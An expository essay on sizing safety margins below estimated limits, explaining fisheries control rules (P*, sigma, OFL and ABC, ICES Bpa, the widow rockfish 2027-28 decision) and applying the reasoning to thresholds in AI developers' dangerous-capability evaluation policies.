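# Safety margins below dangerous-capability thresholds, and the fisheries method of sizing them

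## Why a threshold set at the estimated danger point is crossed half the time

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the point at which people act and the point at which they believe serious harm begins. In published policies, several AI developers describe dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safety measures once a model has them. A margin is useful here because developers must test a model to find out whether it has these capabilities, and the test can be wrong. Fisheries managers face a similar problem. They cannot count the fish in the sea, so they estimate how much catch a population can bear and usually permit somewhat less. In US federal waters, they often calculate the reduction from how far off such estimates tend to be and how large a chance of exceeding the true limit they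 will accept.

The same terms apply to fisheries and AI. The limit is the true level of catch or AI capability beyond which people judge the harm unacceptable, and nobody can observe it directly. The action threshold is the lower, measurable level at which safeguards or a halt must begin. The buffer is the distance between the estimated limit and the action threshold. Setting the buffer to zero means accepting roughly even odds of going past the limit, though it can look like the neutral choice because it takes the best estimate at face value.

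### A catch limit and a release decision

In June 2026 the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends fishing rules for federal waters off Washington, Oregon and California, had to decide how much widow rockfish boats could catch in 2027 and 2028. Its scientific committee estimated that catching more than 6,239 tonnes a year would be overfishing. The catch ceiling could then be set at 6,238 tonnes, one tonne lower, according to the *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on 2027-28 Harvest Specifications, Management Measures* (2026). The council had two other options. Its default rule gave a lower estimate of the limit and a larger buffer below it. A gradual reduction from earlier catches would have allowed 6,720 tonnes a year, but the committee found this non-compliant because it exceeded the estimated limit.

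| Option for 2027 | Estimated limit (tonnes) | Permitted catch (tonnes) | Chance that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 4,916 | 4,596 | 45% |
| One tonne below the estimate | 6,239 | 6,238 | 49.99% |
| Gradual reduction | 6,239 | 6,720 | Over 50% (the committee gave no figure) |

The Pacific Fishery Management Council chose the middle option, listed as "OFL – 1" in its *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)*. This was unusual because the council's groundfish plan normally caps the chance of overshoot at 45 per cent. The committee limited its approach to this case and asked for a proper review before anyone departs from the default rules again.

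A release decision at an AI company can be similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worries that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon. The developer recruits novices, gives some of them access to the model, and asks all of them to attempt a simulation of the core laboratory steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes this design in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Experts have judged that the danger becomes unacceptable once 40 per cent of the novices with the model complete the sequence. In the trial, 39 per cent do. The developer can release the model as it stands, add stronger safeguards first, or hold it back.

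Like the 6,239 tonnes, the 40 per cent mark is an estimate of a limit. The novices may have got less out of the model than more persistent people would, or the experts may have put the danger point too high. In either case, the trial score that really corresponds to the limit is below 40 per cent, and possibly below 39. The errors could equally run the other way, in which case the developer had a larger margin than it thought.

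### Why the odds come out even

If managers set the allowed catch in a hundred fisheries exactly at the estimated limit, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the true limit will be below the allowed catch in about fifty of them. Fleets that take their full allowance in those fisheries will exceed the true limit without breaking any rule. By the same reasoning, if a hundred developers each release a model that scored exactly at the estimated danger point, about fifty of the models will be past the true danger point.

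This argument assumes only that half of the errors fall on each side of the truth. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve, and their size does not matter. Estimates that are usually within 5 per cent of the truth and estimates that are often wrong by half both lead to about fifty overshoots in a hundred. Better data is worth having because it reduces how far the catch exceeds the limit, but it does not change how often this happens. To make overshoots less frequent, managers have to lower the action threshold.

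The argument does assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors may scatter around the truth but don't lean one way on average. If assessments tend to overstate how much fishing a stock can bear, or if tests tend to understate what a model can do, acting at the estimated limit leads to overshoot more than half the time. Errors that lean toward caution have the opposite effect.

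Projections for widow rockfish illustrate these even odds. In *Analysis of annual catch limit alternatives for widow rockfish*, Gertseva and Taylor (2026), of the US fisheries agency, projected the stock's egg production as a fraction of what it would be without fishing. They then calculated the chance that the true fraction was below 0.40, a reference level for a healthy stock, treating each estimate as the median of the possible true values. For 2029, after two years of fishing one tonne below the estimated limit, the projected fraction was 0.402 and the chance of being below the reference level was 49.7 per cent. Under the gradual reduction, the fraction was 0.397 and the chance was 50.5 per cent. These chances are close to one-half because of the median assumption, so they are not independent evidence that real assessments are as likely to be too high as too low.

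The same projections give a sense of how far above the reference level an estimate must be to improve on even odds. In 2025 the estimated fraction was 0.501, a quarter above the reference level, and there was still a 32.6 per cent chance that the true value lay below it. When the estimate is above the reference level, this chance also depends on the size of the error. For 2026 the estimate was 0.456 and the chance was 39.7 per cent. For 2036, under the default rule, the projection was slightly higher at 0.461, but the chance of being below the reference level rose to 43.6 per cent because Gertseva and Taylor assumed more error for years further in the future.

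"Half the time" refers to many decisions. For one stock in one year, the catch either exceeds the single true limit or does not, and the one-half describes the managers' uncertainty about which. The figure also depends on boats catching everything the rules allow. NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions* notes that some US fisheries catch less than their limits, so actual overfishing can be rarer than the calculation suggests.

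Accepting even odds of crossing a threshold is not always reckless. For widow rockfish, two years without a real buffer would lower the projected 2036 stock only slightly, to 45.2 per cent of its unfished level, compared with 46.1 per cent under the default rule. Both projections assume that the default rule and its buffer are back in place in 2029. Both also start from the same central estimate of the stock, so they are little guide to what would happen if that estimate were much too high.

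### What a stock assessment produces

The 6,239 tonnes came from a stock assessment, a statistical model that estimates a fish population from surveys and catch records. Scientists typically multiply the model's estimate of the fishable stock by a harvest rate, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Fact Sheet*. The rate is meant to give the largest average catch the stock can sustain over the long term. The result is the overfishing limit (OFL), the estimated catch above which fishing is overfishing.

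The OFL is only an estimate of the limit. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) defines P* ("P-star") as the probability that the permitted catch exceeds the "true (but unknown)" OFL. In that analysis, a P* of 0.5 means no precautionary reduction.

The reduced figure is the acceptable biological catch, or ABC. Scientists obtain it by lowering the OFL to account for scientific uncertainty. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, this uncertainty can come from the assessment itself, delays in updating it, projecting it forward, or changes in the ecosystem. The fleet's annual catch limit may not exceed the ABC. Because the ABC accounts only for scientific uncertainty, managers can also set a target below the limit in case boats catch more than they should or report their catch late.

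National guidance allows an ABC equal to the OFL, but the Pacific council's plan, according to its fact sheet, always keeps the ABC below the OFL, which probably explains why the gap was a single tonne. The ABC seems to have been set so close to the OFL because the default rule would have cut the widow rockfish catch limit from 11,237 tonnes in 2025 to 4,596. Federal guidelines let councils phase in large reductions over several years to limit disruption to the industry, provided that the ABC never exceeds the OFL, and the committee cited those provisions.

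The estimated limit itself also moved a long way. The OFLs under the default rule and the adopted option differ by 1,323 tonnes, about four times the default rule's 320-tonne buffer. The stock was the same, but the committee had changed the harvest rate, from one that leaves the average fish half of its unfished lifetime egg production to one that should hold the whole stock at 40 per cent of its unfished level. It also declined to let the assessment model determine the best level by itself, because the modellers had fixed in advance a key assumption about how well a depleted stock replaces itself. In the committee's view, this made the model's answer unreliable and "overly precise". An estimate can look more precise than it is when a key quantity has been assumed, and a buffer sized from that apparent precision would be too small.

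Estimates also change between assessments. The OFL for sablefish, a deep-water fish, was 39,085 tonnes in 2025 and is 14,935 tonnes for 2027 under the default rule. The sablefish catch limits for 2025-26 were triple those of the previous two years, according to Headwaters Wire's *US fisheries service sets 2027-28 West Coast groundfish catch limits* (2026). These swings combine real changes in the number of fish with corrections to earlier estimates, and the catch figures alone do not show how much is due to each.

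### What a capability evaluation produces

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of using such tests. In a relative assessment, a developer compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe enough to release. In a bottleneck assessment, the developer tests for a skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the dangerous task with and without the model, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

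These methods differ in how well they support a margin rule. A relative assessment can show that a model is weaker than one already in use, but it doesn't locate a danger point from which to measure a margin. A bottleneck assessment helps if the developer can say what level of the skill is too high. Threat simulation is closest to the fisheries case because it produces a success rate, and experts can try to decide what rate would be unacceptable. It is also slow and needs many people, so developers tend to keep it for models that less demanding tests cannot clear.

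A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with limits on the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger, and with limits on risk itself, such as aviation regulators' limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. People ultimately care about risk, but AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's from which to estimate it, so most developers have settled on capability as a workable stand-in.

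A model that reaches a capability threshold may still be released. Some policies require the developer to put specified safeguards or security measures in place, while others require it to reassess the risk with the safeguards included and decide whether release would be responsible. The results also inform decisions about further development and can sometimes lead to a halt. According to the Forum, it is still an open question how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

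### The three parts of a margin rule

The widow rockfish decision had the three inputs that a margin rule requires. The estimated limit was 6,239 tonnes. To measure error, the committee used a spread, called sigma, of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which treats estimates of twice and half the true value as equally large errors. The tolerated chance of overshoot came to 49.99 per cent. The buffer is calculated from these inputs, so anyone who dislikes the result can see which one to dispute. The first two are scientific questions, but the third is a decision about how much risk to accept, which better data cannot settle.

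The imaginary developer had an estimate of the danger point, 40, but no figure for the error in its trials, and it had not said what chance of overshoot it would accept. A score of 39 might be safely below the danger point if such trials were accurate to a fraction of a point, but might have a nearly even chance of being past it if they were often out by ten.

Fisheries managers write the three parts into a control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns an estimate into a permitted action. A similar rule might help AI developers decide which test result must trigger safeguards or a halt. The comparison is limited to the form of the rule. A fish stock can recover after a bad year, and scientists have assessed many stocks repeatedly, while a dangerous model may be new in kind and its release hard to undo. These differences affect whether developers can fill in the three parts and how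 small a chance of overshoot they should accept.

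## How fisheries compute a catch ceiling below the overfishing limit

Governments agreed in 1995 that fishing should stay a safe distance below dangerous levels, but they did not say how to compute that distance. Scientists in Europe proposed a formula within two years. US scientists published theirs after Congress made annual catch limits compulsory in 2006. Both formulas compute a number from the three parts of a margin rule.

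### From a "very low" risk to a calculated one

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that migrate long distances or straddle the boundary between national waters and the high seas. It requires managers to ensure that "the risk of exceeding limit reference points is very low". A limit reference point is a level of fishing, or of stock size, that managers try not to pass. According to Thompson and Mace (1997), in *The Evolution of Precautionary Approaches to Fisheries Management*, this was a large change, because managers had usually aimed for the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch and had often exceeded it. The agreement made that rate a minimum standard for limits, which implied that fishing should stay well below it.

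Thompson and Mace trace the idea to pollution control, where the precautionary principle guards against irreversible mistakes made in ignorance. Fisheries managers were reluctant to adopt the strict principle because they can probably undo most of their mistakes. They preferred a milder "precautionary approach" that also weighs social and economic costs, and the catch formulas grew out of it.

*The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), links the margin to the probability of passing a reference point. Managers could agree to pass it only 10 per cent of the time instead of 50, but they would have to fish less on average. Managers also set early-warning levels short of a limit to give themselves time to react. FAO noted that these warnings may fail where they are most needed, in fisheries with scarce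 data, because the estimates can be too imprecise to tell the current level of fishing, the warning level and the limit apart.

A 2006 revision of US fisheries law required annual catch limits "at a level such that overfishing does not occur in the fishery", as Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008) recount in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*. The deadline was 2010 for fisheries where overfishing was already happening and 2011 for the rest. Previously, managers could rely on looser controls such as size limits, trip limits or a cap on days at sea. Taken literally, the new wording might rule out all fishing, since any catch carries some risk of exceeding a limit that nobody knows exactly. Shertzer and colleagues proposed to meet the requirement by holding the chance of overfishing in each year at a preset level, P*, which should always be below 0.5.

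Their method simulates several years of fishing. In 2010 Prager and Shertzer described a simpler calculation for managers who need a ceiling for only one year. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) set out a one-line rule, which the Pacific Fishery Management Council adopted for its 2011-12 groundfish limits. Few fisheries bodies had tied their catch reductions to the size of the error before, but the International Whaling Commission had. Its procedure computes a distribution of possible catch limits and sets the limit close to the 40th percentile.

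### Deriving the buffer

The Pacific council's rule is:

**ABC = OFL × exp(σ × z)**

ABC is the catch ceiling and OFL is the estimated overfishing limit. Sigma (σ) is the spread of the estimation error on a logarithmic scale. Scientists on the US west coast estimated it by comparing repeated assessments of the same stocks. The symbol z is the standard normal quantile of P*, the point on a standard bell curve with a share P* of the area to its left. For P* = 0.25, z is −0.674, or 0.674 standard deviations below the centre. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets.

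The derivation starts from an assumption about errors. Assessments tend to be wrong by a proportion rather than by a fixed number of tonnes, and a catch limit cannot be negative. Scientists therefore assume that the error follows a bell curve after they take logarithms, which makes it "lognormal". If T is the true limit and e is an error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then:

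ln(OFL) = ln(T) + e

Managers permit some fraction c of the estimate, so ABC = c × OFL. They overshoot if ABC is greater than T. In logarithms, that happens when:

ln(c) + ln(T) + e > ln(T)

The true limit appears on both sides and cancels, leaving e > −ln(c). Managers can therefore control how often they exceed the limit without knowing its value. They only need to know how large the errors tend to be.

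A bell curve is symmetric, so the chance that e lies above −ln(c) equals the chance that it lies below ln(c). To make that chance equal to P*, managers set ln(c) to σ × z, which is z standard deviations from the centre. Undoing the logarithm gives c = exp(σ × z), the fraction in the rule.

When P* is 0.5, z is zero, because half of a bell curve lies on each side of its centre. The exponent is then zero whatever sigma is, and exp(0) is 1, so the ABC equals the OFL. For any P* below 0.5, z is negative and the ABC falls below the OFL. A larger sigma or a smaller P* then lowers the ABC further.

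The table gives the cut for several choices. The Pacific council first used sigmas of 0.36, 0.72 and 1.44 for stocks with rich, moderate and poor data. The 0.50 column matches the sigma in the widow rockfish decision of 2026.

| P* | z | Cut at σ = 0.36 | Cut at σ = 0.50 | Cut at σ = 0.72 | Cut at σ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | −0.126 | 4.4% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 16.6% |
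| 0.40 | −0.253 | 8.7% | 11.9% | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| 0.25 | −0.674 | 21.6% | 28.6% | 38.5% | 62.1% |
| 0.10 | −1.282 | 37.0% | 47.3% | 60.3% | 84.2% |
| 0.05 | −1.645 | 44.7% | 56.1% | 69.4% | 90.6% |

A stock with an OFL of 1,000 tonnes illustrates the row for P* = 0.25. At sigma 0.36, the exponent is 0.36 × −0.674 = −0.243. Since exp(−0.243) is 0.784, the ceiling is 784 tonnes, a cut of 21.6 per cent. The ceiling falls to 714 tonnes at sigma 0.50 (exponent −0.337), 615 tonnes at 0.72 (−0.486) and 379 tonnes at 1.44 (−0.971).

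The choice of P* can affect the size of the cut much more than the quality of the data does. At P* = 0.45, a stock with four times the error of another gets a cut only about 12 percentage points deeper. Lowering P* from 0.45 to 0.05 at the lowest sigma deepens the cut by 40 points.

### The rule in use

For the 2011 season the Pacific council chose P* = 0.45 for stocks with rich data and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the others. The ceilings that Ralston and colleagues list follow the formula closely. For nearly all individually managed stocks, they were 96, 83 or 69 per cent of the OFL, depending on the quality of the data. The final catch limits were often much lower, for reasons that had little to do with estimation error. Widow rockfish, for example, had a ceiling of 96 per cent of its OFL, but the council set the annual catch limit at 12 per cent. Such cuts can help rebuild depleted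 stocks, protect other species that boats catch by accident, or meet economic and ecological aims.

Managers can also use the rule in reverse to find the P* that a proposed catch implies. They divide the catch by the OFL, take the logarithm, divide by sigma and look up the result on a bell curve. In the 2026 decision, a catch of 6,238 tonnes, an OFL of 6,239 tonnes and a sigma of 0.5 give the 49.99 per cent that the council's scientific committee reported. For the 6,720 tonnes under the gradual reduction, the same calculation gives about 56 per cent. The default ceiling of 4,596 tonnes implies a sigma of roughly 0.54 at P* = 0.45, slightly above 0.5, probably because scientists assume more error for years further from the assessment.

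P* sets how often the catch exceeds the limit, but not by how much. Suppose two stocks have a P* of 0.45, one with a sigma of 0.36 and the other with 1.44. Under the formula's assumptions, the chance that the ceiling is more than double the true limit is about 2 per cent for the first stock and 27 per cent for the second. Managers who care about severe overfishing would want a lower P* where the data are poor. The Pacific council made a small move in that direction by choosing 0.40 for those stocks.

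The formula is also sensitive to bias because it assumes that errors centre on zero. If assessments typically overstate the limit by 20 per cent, a buffer designed for a 45 per cent chance of overshoot at sigma 0.36 gives a chance of about 65 per cent. Estimating the bias and removing it first is a better remedy than using a larger sigma to widen the buffer.

The sigma of 0.36 also leaves out some error. It covers mistakes in estimating how many fish there are, but Ralston and colleagues treated the harvest rate as error-free, which they call "an obvious simplification". They regard their figure as a lower bound. The widow rockfish decision showed how much a change in the harvest rate can matter. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding a harvest-rate error of 0.36 to a stock-size error of 0.36 would give a total sigma of 0.51.

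### Why the European buffer lies above the limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments on fishing, applies the same mathematics to the size of the stock. Its limit, Blim, is the weight of spawning fish below which a stock runs a high risk of producing fewer young. According to ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022), a safety margin for the uncertainty of the estimate leads from Blim to a higher level, the precautionary biomass or Bpa. The formula is:

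**Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × σ)**

Here sigma is the error in the estimate of current spawning biomass, again on a logarithmic scale, and 1.645 is the number from the last row of the table without its minus sign. Scientists compare the current stock with Bpa to check whether they are at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above Blim, according to Magnusson's *Bpa from Blim*, a manual page for the software that computes Bpa. With a sigma of 0.2, Bpa is exp(1.645 × 0.2), or about 1.4, times Blim.

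The sign changes because a catch limit is a maximum, with the buffer below it, and a biomass limit is a minimum, with the buffer above it. Too large a catch harms the stock, and so do too few spawning fish. ICES's 2017 guidelines contained both versions. For the fishing rate, which also has a maximum, Magnusson gives the precautionary level as the limit times exp(−1.645 × σ). An ICES study group had earlier suggested a factor of 2 in place of 1.645. Thompson and Mace noted in 1997 that this would cut the permitted fishing rate to about half the limit if σ were as high as 0.35.

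ICES still uses the biomass formula. Its advice for a hake stock (ICES, 2025) gives a Blim of 61,563 tonnes of spawning females and a sigma of 0.147. The multiplier is therefore exp(0.242), or 1.274, and Bpa is 78,405 tonnes. But the rule for the fishing rate has changed. The same advice defines the precautionary rate as the one that keeps the stock above Blim with 95 per cent probability. ICES's standard method finds such rates by simulating the stock over many years, accounting for natural variation in the population as well as errors in the estimate.

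ICES's standard rule for long-lived stocks bases the advised fishing rate on a trigger level, often equal to the precautionary level, Bpa. Above the trigger, boats may fish at the rate that gives the largest long-term catch. Below it, the advised rate falls in proportion to the stock. The hake trigger is 78,405 tonnes and the full rate is 0.24, so an estimate of 70,000 tonnes would lower the rate to about 0.21. If the stock would end the year below Blim even without fishing, ICES advises a catch of zero.

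ICES also uses a multiplier of 1.4 for some stocks that have no full assessment. For one stock tracked by catch per fishing trip, ICES (2025) set the trigger at 1,000 kilograms per trip, which is 1.4 times the lowest catch rate on record. The latest rate was 927 kilograms, so ICES reduced the advised catch by 7 per cent, then by another 5 per cent to keep the stock above its limit with 95 per cent probability. The 1.4 matches the biomass formula at a sigma of 0.2, so ICES apparently uses a standard value for these stocks instead of a measured error.

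ICES is revising its guidance on reference points. A workshop report from ICES (2022) called the guidelines "complex, convoluted and not always well understood or followed". ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* (2024) left the definition of the trigger level and the target fishing rate to further work.

The 5 per cent behind the European formula and the Pacific council's 45 per cent refer to different events, so the lower figure is not necessarily stricter. The European figure concerns a stock falling below Blim, where it may fail to replace itself. The Pacific figure concerns a catch above the OFL. A catch slightly over that limit is slightly more than the stock can sustain at its most productive, and managers can correct it the following year. Olson (2016), in *Reference Points*, a brief for the Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that experts disagree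 about whether the most productive fishing rate should count as a limit. Some hold that it should not, because exceeding it does no serious or irreversible damage. Anyone borrowing a P* from fisheries would therefore need to check what kind of limit it applies to.

### A second buffer for imperfect control

Managers can set an annual catch target (ACT) below the ABC to allow for management uncertainty, the chance that the actual catch differs from what they intended. Shertzer and colleagues say this uncertainty can result from late reporting, weak enforcement, unpredictable behaviour by fishers and rules that control catch only indirectly.

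Managers can size this second buffer in the same way. In the earlier example, an OFL of 1,000 tonnes, a sigma of 0.36 and a P* of 0.25 give a ceiling of 784 tonnes. Suppose actual catches scatter around the target with a logarithmic spread of 0.2. If managers accept a one-in-four chance that the catch exceeds the ceiling, they multiply 784 by exp(−0.674 × 0.2) and get a target of 685 tonnes.

Using two buffers gives more protection than the probability attached to either one suggests. The catch exceeds the true limit only if the errors in science and management add up to more than both buffers combined. If the errors are independent, their combined spread is 0.41, and a target of 685 tonnes has an 18 per cent chance of leading to overfishing. Managers who wanted a 25 per cent chance could apply one buffer to the combined spread and aim for 757 tonnes. Separate buffers have a practical advantage,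 because scientists can be responsible for one and managers for the other.

If managers skipped the second buffer and aimed for the full 784 tonnes, the chance of overfishing would rise only from 25 to 28 per cent. When independent errors combine, the larger one accounts for most of the total, so better control of the boats does little to compensate for a poor assessment.

### Simulating the years ahead

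The one-line rule gives a ceiling for one year, but managers often have to set catches for several years before the next assessment. The catch in the first year affects how many fish remain in the second. US law also defines overfishing by the rate at which fishing kills fish, while managers control tonnes, and the relation between the two changes with the size and age of the stock. Shertzer and colleagues deal with both problems by simulation:

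1. Create thousands of copies of the stock that differ in the number and ages of their fish, to represent uncertainty about its current state.
2. Choose a trial catch target, and draw an actual catch for each copy from a distribution around that target.
3. Calculate the fishing rate that each catch implies for its copy.
4. Compare these rates with the range of plausible values for the limiting rate, to get the probability of overfishing.
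5. Raise or lower the target until that probability equals P*.
6. Move every copy forward a year by adding young fish and removing natural deaths and the catch.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each remaining year.

The method accounts for uncertainty in the limit itself, which the Pacific council's sigma of 0.36 does not. It also combines scientific and management uncertainty in a single calculation that produces a catch target directly.

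Shertzer and colleagues tested the method on gag, a grouper that lives off the southeastern United States. The latest assessment had found that overfishing was under way and the stock was at nearly 90 per cent of its most productive size. They simulated 10,000 copies of the stock from 2005 to 2014, with the new catch levels starting in 2008. In the main example, P* was 0.1 and the typical deviation of the catch from its target was 20 per cent. Before 2008, overfishing occurred in at least half of the copies. From 2008 on, it occurred at the chosen rate of 10 per cent. Fishing rates fell, the spawning stock grew, and the permitted catch then rose.

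Step 5 forces the simulation to produce the 10 per cent, so that figure is not evidence that the method works at sea. The comparisons between runs are more informative. When catches followed their targets more closely, boats could take more fish at the same risk. A lower P* meant smaller catches at first, but the stock grew faster, so the gap in catch between cautious and less cautious policies narrowed over time. Olson cites a similar estimate for fishing in general, that fishing at three-quarters of the most productive rate still yields at least 94 per cent of the maximum catch, from a stock about a quarter larger or more. A fishery can recover much of the catch it gives up for its buffer, because the fish that boats leave in the water grow and breed.

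Even a low annual P* adds up over the years. If the years are independent, the chance of overfishing at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − P*)^T. For gag, a P* of 0.1 over the seven managed years gives a 52 per cent chance. To keep the seven-year chance at 10 per cent, managers would need an annual P* of about 0.015. The years are unlikely to be fully independent, because an assessment that overstates the stock in one year will probably overstate it in the next. The chance of overfishing at least once is then lower than the formula gives, but overfishing that occurs is likely to continue until a new assessment corrects the error.

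## How fisheries measure the error of an assessment

The catch formula needs a value for sigma, the spread of the estimation error. Scientists on the US west coast based sigma on how much successive assessments of the same fish disagreed. A stock assessment usually comes with its own standard error, but they found that it was typically only about half as large as this disagreement.

### What a model's own error leaves out

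An assessment model finds the stock size that best fits the surveys and catch records. Scientists then calculate how quickly the fit worsens as they move away from that size. If it worsens quickly, few other sizes are plausible and the standard error is small. (Formally, they invert the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the fit curves around its best point.)

This calculation assumes the rest of the model is correct, so it misses errors in quantities that analysts fix in advance, as they did for widow rockfish. Ralston and colleagues found such fixed quantities in almost all the assessments they reviewed. One example is natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing. Analysts also decide which data to include, how much weight to give each source, and how the chance of catching a fish depends on its size.

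Having less data can make an assessment look more precise. Analysts with little data hold more quantities fixed, so fewer can vary and the reported error shrinks. Scientists at a workshop discussed the same effect in simple models and acknowledged it as an "ongoing, difficult problem", according to the summary in *Characterizing and Presenting Assessment Uncertainty* (Carmichael, 2010).

The latest assessment of shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had a standard error of 9 per cent, the joint lowest of the 17 stocks that Ralston and colleagues studied, yet its three assessments disagreed more than those of any other stock. The main reason was new evidence that the gear tends to miss the largest fish. A shortage of large fish in the catch suggests that they are dead if analysts assume that the gear catches them well, but many may still be alive if the gear misses them.

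### Comparing repeated assessments

Each new assessment re-estimates the stock for past years as well as the present. Scientists assessed Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks on the coast, 15 times in 18 years, and their estimates of the spawning stock in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The actual 1985 stock was the same each time, so the fivefold range is entirely error.

Ralston and colleagues collected 81 assessments of 17 data-rich stocks, with between two and 15 for each. Fifteen of the stocks were groundfish, which live near the seabed, and the others were Pacific sardine and Pacific mackerel. They left out routine updates, because the council's rules strictly limit how far an update can depart from the previous full assessment. They then measured the spread as follows:

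1. For each stock and past year, gather the estimates of biomass from all the assessments that cover that year.
2. Take the logarithm of each estimate and average the logarithms.
3. Subtract the average from each logarithm to get a set of deviations.
4. Pool the deviations for all stocks, using only the last 20 years of each series, and calculate their standard deviation.

The result was 0.358, which they rounded to 0.36. On a bell curve, that puts about two-thirds of estimates between 70 and 143 per cent of the central value. This variation among assessments converts to 37 per cent, compared with an average standard error of 18 per cent within a single assessment. The variation among assessments exceeded the standard error for 13 of the 17 stocks. Sardine was the clearest exception, with a standard error of 41 per cent but assessments that agreed fairly well.

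The figure does not depend much on how it is calculated. The method gave an average of 0.337 across stocks. Measuring deviations from the latest assessment instead of the mean gave 0.307, and comparing every pair of assessments gave 0.382. Shortening the period to 15, 10 or 5 years gave values between 0.338 and 0.371.

Individual stocks varied far more, from 0.103 for darkblotched rockfish to 0.923 for shortspine thornyhead. Ralston and colleagues still recommended a single sigma for all data-rich stocks, because most stocks had too few assessments for a reliable individual figure and a statistical test showed no evidence that rockfish, flatfish and the other groups differed. The council also needed catch ceilings for most of the roughly 90 species in its groundfish plan, but scientists had assessed fewer than 30 per cent of them.

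### Errors that all the assessments share

This method measures how far assessments fall from their own average, which may be far from the truth. If every assessment of a stock assumes the same wrong natural mortality, or relies on a survey that misses the same rocky ground, the assessments can agree closely and all be wrong. Successive assessments reuse most of the same data, and nearly all those on the west coast use the same modelling software, so the deviations are not independent, as Ralston and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated their 95 per cent confidence interval for sigma, 0.342 to 0.374, as if the 991 deviations from 81 assessments were independent, so it is too narrow.

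When a stock has few assessments, they may also agree closely by chance. Darkblotched rockfish had the lowest spread, 0.103, from three assessments. In *Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management*, Privitera-Johnson (2019) repeated the calculation with six assessments and got 0.274. The spread for widow rockfish rose from 0.241 with five assessments to 0.418 with seven.

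The method could overstate the error because it counts old assessments equally with new ones, and assessments should improve as data accumulate. But participants in the 2010 workshop saw no decline in variance across successive west coast estimates. They suggested that changes of assessment team and review panel might be adding variation that offset the improvements.

A sigma estimated for one coast may not suit another. Ralston and colleagues warn that the local data and assessment "culture" may be distinctive. A later study comparing repeated assessments found that variation differed by region, according to the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*.

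### From the size of the stock to the catch limit

Managers apply sigma to the OFL, but the 0.36 describes error in estimates of the spawning stock's size. Two assessments can give the same weight of spawning fish but different estimates of how many younger fish there are, how fast they grow, or which sizes boats catch. Each of these affects how much the fleet can safely catch next year.

In *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019) measured the spread of the overfishing limit (OFL) directly. They took each assessment's estimate of the stock in a past year, projected it one year forward, and applied the council's standard harvest rate to calculate the OFL. They repeated this for every starting year from 1994 to 2008, then compared the results across assessments of the same stock. The projections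 needed detailed output that had been kept only for recent assessments, so the study was limited to 18 assessments of seven stocks.

Sigma was more than 40 per cent larger for the OFL than for spawning biomass, whether or not the projections included random variation in recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year.

| One-year projections | Sigma for spawning biomass | Sigma for the OFL |
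|---|---|---|
| Without random recruitment | 0.384 | 0.562 |
| With random recruitment | 0.318 | 0.452 |

The choice of stocks does not explain the increase. When Privitera-Johnson and Punt applied the older method to the same 18 assessments, they got only 0.286. Projections over 25 years also gave a larger sigma for the OFL than for biomass, though the gap was smaller.

Adding random recruitment lowers sigma, even though it adds a source of error. Most of the drop probably comes from how the runs were counted. To estimate a spread from two assessments, statisticians divide the sum of squared deviations by one instead of two, because deviations from the pair's own average are too small. With random recruitment, Privitera-Johnson and Punt ran each assessment 100 times and counted every run separately. For two assessments, they therefore divided the sum for 200 runs by 199, which removed almost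 all of the correction. That alone would lower sigma by 29 per cent for a stock with two assessments. Canary rockfish and lingcod each had two, and their sigmas fell by 31 and 29 per cent. If this reading is right, 0.562 is the better estimate of how much the assessments disagree.

Even the larger figure leaves out some error. Privitera-Johnson and Punt assumed that growth, natural mortality and stock productivity stay constant, although there is evidence that they change for several stocks. Like the 0.36, their sigma leaves out any error in the standard harvest rate.

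### A sigma that grows with age

In March 2019 the council's scientific committee recommended raising sigma for data-rich stocks from 0.36 to 0.50, and the council adopted the change. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) gives the reasoning. The committee preferred the projections with random recruitment, which at that stage gave 0.439. Because the seven stocks had more consistent assessments than the full set of 17, the committee scaled this figure up by the ratio of the two groups' spreads in biomass: 0.439 × 0.389 / 0.342 = 0.50. Starting from 0.562 would have given about 0.64. At a P* of 0.45, the cut would then be 7.7 per cent instead of 6.1, so the choice made little difference to the catch.

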